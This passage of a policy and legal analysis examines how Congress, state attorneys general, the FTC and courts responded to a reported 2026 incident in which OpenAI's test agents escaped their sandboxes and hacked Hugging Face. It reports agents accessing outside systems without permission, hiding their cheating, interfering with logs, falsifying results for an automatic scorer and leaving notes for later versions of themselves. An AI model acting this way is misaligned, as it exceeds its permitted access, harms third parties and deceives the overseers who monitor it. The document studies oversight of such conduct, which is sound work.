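ARI also objects that the FRONTIER Act would still let developers decide for themselves whether to release a risky model, and that the government could step in only if the danger were imminent. It further objects that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. Anyone could confidentially report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary, but the bill would not protect an employee who did so from dismissal. Such protection would help sources like the team that noticed the message board in late May.

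### Competition with China

Senators argued about China at Hawley's September 30 hearing, Liu reported. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place" because limits on American developers would put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not adopt similar ones. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wanted stronger safeguards but warned that China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which severely restricts the internet and social media, would let rogue AI agents "go crazy" in an economy it controls so closely.

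Gallego had a point about the Chinese government's interests, but censoring speech is a different skill from containing an agent during a test. Nobody at the hearing offered evidence about how Chinese developers run such tests.

The objection is much stronger against a pause than against these bills, because a developer can file a report or let in an auditor without stopping its training. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power could stop work on a model, but only after a finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Preparing for auditors would still take staff away from research, and the sponsors have published no estimate of the burden. But OpenAI paused part of its own training after the hack to finish security work. If better oversight prevents one such interruption, it may save more time than it takes.

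### Whether the auditors would be good enough

Outside audits work only if the auditors understand the systems and are independent enough to criticise the developers. Few organisations have the skills to assess a frontier developer, and many of their experts have worked for one or depend on its cooperation. A strict regulator might count METR's free use of OpenAI's models in August as a conflict of interest and exclude METR, one of the most experienced candidates.

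The FRONTIER Act has some useful protections. An IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and describe its methods and its staff's qualifications before getting a licence. It could lose the licence if models it approved turned out to be inadequately protected. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether the IVO market was large enough and truly independent.

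But each developer would choose its own IVO, so a company could look for a lenient one. The bill bars a company from tying a compliance auditor's pay to the result, but it leaves most of the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the Commerce Department. An IVO would also be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. Few organisations would risk taking on the work without some protection, since a single disaster could bankrupt them, but immunity this broad would leave the threat of losing a licence as nearly their only incentive to be careful.

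The regulator could instead assign an IVO to each developer and pay the IVO from a fee on the industry. That would remove the IVO's incentive to please the developer and avoid the kind of conflict of interest that the House committee found at Boeing.

### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei of Anthropic opposes a general pause but proposed stricter legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The government would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and be able to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

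This plan would cover more of what went wrong at OpenAI than the FRONTIER Act would, because officials could act during training, when the agents' behaviour was taking shape. The objection about China also applies more strongly to this plan. If the American lead is only a few months, waiting up to 90 days for each major advance would use up much of it.

Trump's adviser David Sacks dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control, often by imposing costs that burden new competitors but that established companies can easily bear. The suspicion is reasonable when the head of a leading company asks for rules. Anthropic already has outside evaluators on its premises, so a requirement to admit them would cost it less than it would cost a rival that has none.

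Still, a company's support for a rule doesn't make the rule bad. Amodei's waiting period would first affect the developers with the strongest models, including Anthropic. A delay for everyone could also preserve the leaders' position, so its effect on competition depends on details that legislators would have to settle. The FRONTIER Act addresses the concern about competition more directly because its costliest duties, including the use of an IVO, would apply only to companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years.

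Regulatory capture is a more serious danger after a law has passed. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so companies would have a continuing reason to lobby for increases. Each increase would shrink the law's coverage, and only Congress could expand it again.

### How far the bills have got

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its science committee on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action in early September. On September 17, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. The article describes one bill that would require transparency, incident reporting and outside audits. That description fits the FRONTIER Act, so a committee may have approved it in the meantime.

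Moran's reporting bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on June 25 with no other sponsor, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). In August, Lieu was still urging Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act by the end of the year. By early December there was no sign that either chamber had passed any of the three bills.

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). One Senate bill, the Secure AI Development Act, would improve the tracking of AI incidents. AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) dates the bill's introduction to July 21, the day of OpenAI's admission, and lists no co-sponsors.

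Hawley's later bill, announced on September 29, would rely on liability. At the hearing the next day, he summed up the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it". Paul Ohm urged senators to consider strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for agents that cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Hugging Face suffered no deaths or physical injuries, so to use such a rule it would have had to argue that a library of AI models counts as critical infrastructure.

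President Trump is the largest obstacle to these bills. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that he still opposed regulation and that members of Congress were far from consensus. He signed the accord two weeks later but has not backed a bill to turn it into law.

The current bills expire on January 3, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The Democratic majority could then drop the limits on state law, which would bring the FRONTIER Act much closer to the requests in the letter. But those limits are the part most likely to win over Republicans, whose votes the Democrats would need to override a veto. An override takes 290 votes in the House if all 435 members vote, and the Democrats have won at least 258 seats.

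## What states, regulators and courts have done

On August 24, while Congress was away for the summer, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the hack. No congressional committee is known to have done so. State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can demand documents and testimony under laws much older than frontier AI. Most Senate committee chairs need a committee vote or the other party's consent to issue a subpoena, but attorneys general do not. Private plaintiffs can also obtain a company's records if a judge lets their lawsuit reach discovery, the stage in which each side must hand over relevant evidence.

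| Who acted | When (2026) | Legal basis | What they want | Public position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 state attorneys general | August 3 | Consumer and privacy laws, in general terms | OpenAI to keep its records and stop such tests | No joint lawsuit known |
| Alabama | August 24 | Deceptive Trade Practices Act | Documents and names | No answer published |
| California | Subpoena September 30, lawsuit November 16 | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance | Court orders, penalties and surrender of profits | Lawsuit pending |
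| FTC | Subpoenas by mid-October | Power over unfair or deceptive practices | Documents and testimony | No charges known |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit | Lawsuit September 29 | Computer-access law, through the Unfair Competition Law | An injunction, no damages | No ruling known |
| Florida | Lawsuit June 1, new request September 28 | Consumer law, negligence, strict liability and others | A halt to new models without independent guardrails | No ruling known |

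### Fifteen attorneys general, then one subpoena

Three days after the coalition's letter, the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to Sam Altman under the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General (2026). They asked OpenAI to preserve 11 kinds of material, including anything about how it discovered the intrusion, the notes an agent had apparently left for later versions of itself, and any concerns about safeguards in testing. If OpenAI destroyed such material and a lawsuit followed, a court could penalise it. Stan (2026) pointed out in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* that a notice like this is a usual first step towards litigation. It does not oblige a company to show anyone its records.

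The attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI stop all internal tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them "in a controlled and responsible way". The coalition had not asked for anything this drastic. Developers use such tests to learn what a new model can do, so a long halt would have made that harder. OpenAI was free to refuse unless a court ordered it to comply. All 15 attorneys general are Republicans, so the state-level pressure on OpenAI began with the party that FedScoop expected to resist it in Congress.

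Steve Marshall of Alabama, one of the 15, turned the request into an order three weeks later. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) describes an inquiry into whether OpenAI broke the state's consumer protection laws. The order itself, the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), contains 16 requests. Among other things, OpenAI must:

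- name every employee involved in the testing that led to the intrusion;
- produce everything about when and how it became aware of the intrusion;
- name every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing, and produce the related documents;
- produce documents on other cases in which its models entered systems without permission.

OpenAI may black out only legally privileged material, and it must explain each omission. These terms are much stricter than those OpenAI gave METR and Redwood. Investigators would know from the names alone whom to question about letting the test continue on June 27 and restarting it on July 7.

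Marshall's legal basis is less impressive than his list of requests. Alabama's law covers deceptive trade practices, and no consumer in Alabama bought the research model. He would have a stronger case if OpenAI had misled paying customers about how carefully it worked. Neither side appears to have published a response to the subpoena.

Several states had already subpoenaed OpenAI in June over the safety of its chatbot's users, according to Fortune (2026). The company promised to respond "constructively".

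### California's subpoena and lawsuit

In 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring and signed a binding agreement with the company. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. Some of OpenAI's promises were therefore already binding when the coalition called on Congress to investigate.

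California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30 (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On November 16, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco.

The suit combines two older bodies of law, unfair competition and public nuisance. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it left safeguards off and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. A public nuisance is interference with a right shared by a whole community, and Bonta argues that future escapes could threaten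 almost anything connected to the internet. If a court agreed, it could order OpenAI to remove the danger before anyone else is harmed.

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Branch, of Public Citizen, used nearly the same words in July, but Bonta can now point to the alert on June 27 and the restart on July 7. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI became aware of the attack when Hugging Face informed it, but in OpenAI's own chronology an internal alert prompted the investigation on July 19.

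The suit has also produced a count of how often OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing. The company acknowledged more than 80 such incidents to Bonta's investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Casar and Blumenthal had both asked for this kind of information but could not compel an answer. The count depends heavily on what qualifies as an incident. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) mentions reports of tens of thousands of possible cases of problematic behaviour by agents, many of which may have been trivial.

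Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. Bonta says the company answered his subpoena with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Those materials would not show what staff told each other in May and June. Discovery in the lawsuit might, but OpenAI can first ask the judge to dismiss the case.

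Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, plus restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, about what METR and Redwood estimated their free use of OpenAI's models was worth. The total would be far larger if the court counted every user it found OpenAI had misled. But a court order about how OpenAI runs its tests could matter more than the money to a company of its size.

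### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC confirmed at the end of September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). In mid-October CBS News reported, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The agency did not say whether OpenAI was among those companies.

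The FTC relies on its general power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. Hugging Face's users could hardly have avoided an attack by OpenAI's agents, but the injury may be hard to call substantial. Xinhua reported that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets and no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. As in California, a claim that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards may be easier to prove.

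The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of this law, but it can impose long-term requirements. Its data security orders often last 20 years and require an independent assessor to check the company's security every two years. A similar order for OpenAI's test environments would come close to the independent oversight the coalition wants. The FTC would first have to prove a violation or persuade OpenAI to settle.

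The inquiry is also the clearest federal use of compulsory powers so far. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, noted that such formal probes were increasing just as companies began to adopt the White House's self-regulatory framework. The administration was asking companies to regulate themselves while ordering some of them to produce documents.

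### Whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the hack

Bonta's complaint cites only the unfair competition and nuisance laws on its cover, although California also has a statute written for companies like OpenAI. SB 53, in force since January 1, was the first law in the country to regulate frontier developers, according to Hirst and Hossain, in *California Continues to Lead on AI With New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. It covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

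1. Somebody gains access to a model's weights (the files that make up the model) without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk, by the same thresholds of deaths and damage as in the FRONTIER Act, materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

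The hack is not known to have injured anyone or caused damage on that scale, so only the provision on deception might apply. Painter testified that the agents had tried to hide their cheating and interfere with logs. The exemption for tests should not have protected OpenAI, because ExploitGym was designed to provoke hacking of the test machines, not deception of OpenAI. But METR and Redwood found only small falsifications aimed at the automatic scorer, and California would also have to show that the deception revealed a greater risk of catastrophe. Since a lawyer could argue either side, Arnold and Llerena seem right to call the matter "far from clear". The Next Web's report that the incident fell outside the rules is plausible but too definite.

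There is no public evidence that OpenAI reported the hack to the Office of Emergency Services. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests, so the company could have filed one without outsiders knowing. OpenAI has not told Casar which agencies it informed.

SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that addresses internal use and the possibility that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of these internal risks, normally every three months. But these provisions apply to a badly isolated sandbox only if it contributes to a catastrophic risk, and the law gives no inspector the right to examine one.

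The 15-day deadline is also slow. Counted from July 5, when the server takeover was discovered, it would have ended on July 20, a week after Hugging Face had stopped the attack. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline, but the state laws share one definition of an incident, so a shorter deadline would not have helped if the takeover did not meet that definition. The Next Web reported that OpenAI wants California to toughen its law.

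Bonta may still be able to use SB 53 indirectly, through the Unfair Competition Law, which lets the state sue over a business practice that breaks another law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks and forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. If any of those policies were part of its published framework, Bonta could also seek penalties under SB 53 directly. One such breach could cost OpenAI up to $1 million, as much as 400 ordinary violations of the Unfair Competition Law.

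### A lawsuit under the hacking law

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco seven weeks before Bonta did. Its complaint relies on California's main anti-hacking law, which prohibits "knowingly" accessing a computer system without permission. LASST alleges that OpenAI did this to Hugging Face's systems through its agents, took or used Hugging Face's data, and introduced a "computer contaminant" into those systems.

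Under a state law that took effect in January, OpenAI cannot avoid liability by arguing that the agents "autonomously caused the harm". The law applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system. LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. According to Lotz, it argues that OpenAI's employees or officers either knew about the access or were wilfully blind to it. The decision on June 27 gives this some support, because staff let the test continue after seeing agents use the package server as a way into the network. But staff could have known that agents had got out of their sandboxes without knowing that they would attack Hugging Face.

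LASST also has to show that it has a right to sue. Hugging Face was the victim, and Bot Mutiny recounts that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED the group went ahead because the "obvious potential plaintiff" was not taking action. LASST says that its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to briefing regulators, civil society groups and the public on the incident. In 2023, in a case that the California Medical Association brought against the insurer Aetna, California's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a sufficient injury, as long as the group had not spent it on the lawsuit itself, so OpenAI will probably examine LASST's hours closely.

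LASST wants a court to forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through AI agents that it develops or uses. It is not seeking damages. The hacking law already forbids such access, so the order's main effect would be to put OpenAI in contempt of court if it happened again. The word "knowingly" could weaken the order, because OpenAI says it did not know what its agents were doing in July. Whitmer hopes an injunction would push OpenAI and its competitors to change how they develop models.

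OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri called the hack a serious incident but said the lawsuit was "completely without merit". Bonta's suit now raises many of the same issues in the same court, and as a state attorney general, he does not have to prove that he was personally harmed to bring it.

### Who pays when an agent causes harm

Paul Ohm, the Georgetown law professor who testified at Hawley's hearing, told the senators that existing law offers several ways to hold companies accountable, including negligence and product liability claims in state courts, as well as the laws on unfair and deceptive practices. But he would prefer a clear statute, and told Liu that relying on existing law would mean "a lot of confusing case law".

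Negligence looks like the more promising of the two claims for Hugging Face. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this caused its losses. Restarting the tests two days after discovering that someone had taken over the package server would be strong evidence of carelessness. However, courts often refuse to award damages for negligence when the loss is purely financial, and Hugging Face's costs are probably mostly for investigation and repair. OpenAI could also ask the court to reduce any award because of the flaws in Hugging Face's own systems.

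Product liability is a poor fit because it normally covers defective products that a company has put on the market, and OpenAI had not sold or released the research model. A product liability claim might work better against a company whose publicly released agent damaged a customer's files.

Ohm also warned that criminal laws requiring proof of human intent are difficult to apply to autonomous systems. Some of the agents described their conduct in their reasoning as "out of scope and unethical", according to LASST's complaint, which cites METR. Such a statement from a human hacker could be used as evidence of intent. But an agent cannot stand trial, and nothing public suggests that anyone at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face. The state law on autonomous AI removes a defence in civil cases, but it does not resolve this problem because it does not treat a machine's intent as a person's.

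Strict liability would avoid these arguments, but Ohm proposed it only for physical harm and damage to critical infrastructure. That limit makes sense if the aim is to make developers most careful about the gravest harms without exposing them to a lawsuit over every failed test. Under it, victims of a hack like July's would still have to prove fault, though the developer would hold most of the evidence.

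Victims also can't use a liability rule unless they know whom to sue. Hugging Face didn't know who had attacked it until OpenAI told it, and Australia didn't learn of the Medicare breach for months. A developer that faced strict liability but had no duty to report would have a stronger reason not to disclose an incident.

### How far this answers the letter

These actions show that OpenAI was always subject to the law. By the end of November, at least two states and a federal agency had used compulsory powers over AI safety incidents, and one of the states had obtained a count that Congress lacked. But the coalition's complaint was about the absence of meaningful federal oversight, which state lawsuits cannot disprove. The FTC's inquiry weakens that complaint somewhat, but the agency is investigating under a general consumer law and has no rules on how a developer should contain a model during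 a test.

The letter has a stronger case on prevention. When staff at OpenAI let the test continue on June 27, no federal or state official had to approve the decision, and the company probably did not have to tell anyone. Attorneys general began to ask about it only after Hugging Face had been hacked and OpenAI had admitted what happened. They also need staff who can understand the answers. Hirst and Hossain noted that Bonta's office has announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

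Florida is trying to prevent another incident. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, had sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, before the hack, over the dangers of ChatGPT, with claims including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that on September 28 Uthmeier asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT. His reason, according to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026), is that OpenAI cannot regulate its own technology. If a judge granted the order, OpenAI would need an independent check before development, which neither SB 53 nor the White House accord requires. But a Florida circuit court would be deciding how a San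 Francisco company may do research, in a case that began with a different complaint, and OpenAI would certainly appeal.

State power also depends partly on Congress. The FRONTIER Act would displace much of SB 53 but leave general consumer laws in place, so Bonta could probably still bring a suit like this one. A win or settlement could bind OpenAI before any federal statute does, for example by requiring it to isolate its tests properly and admit an outside monitor. The rules would apply only to OpenAI, so Anthropic and Meta, which disclosed their own escapes last summer, would have no such duty unless somebody sued them too.
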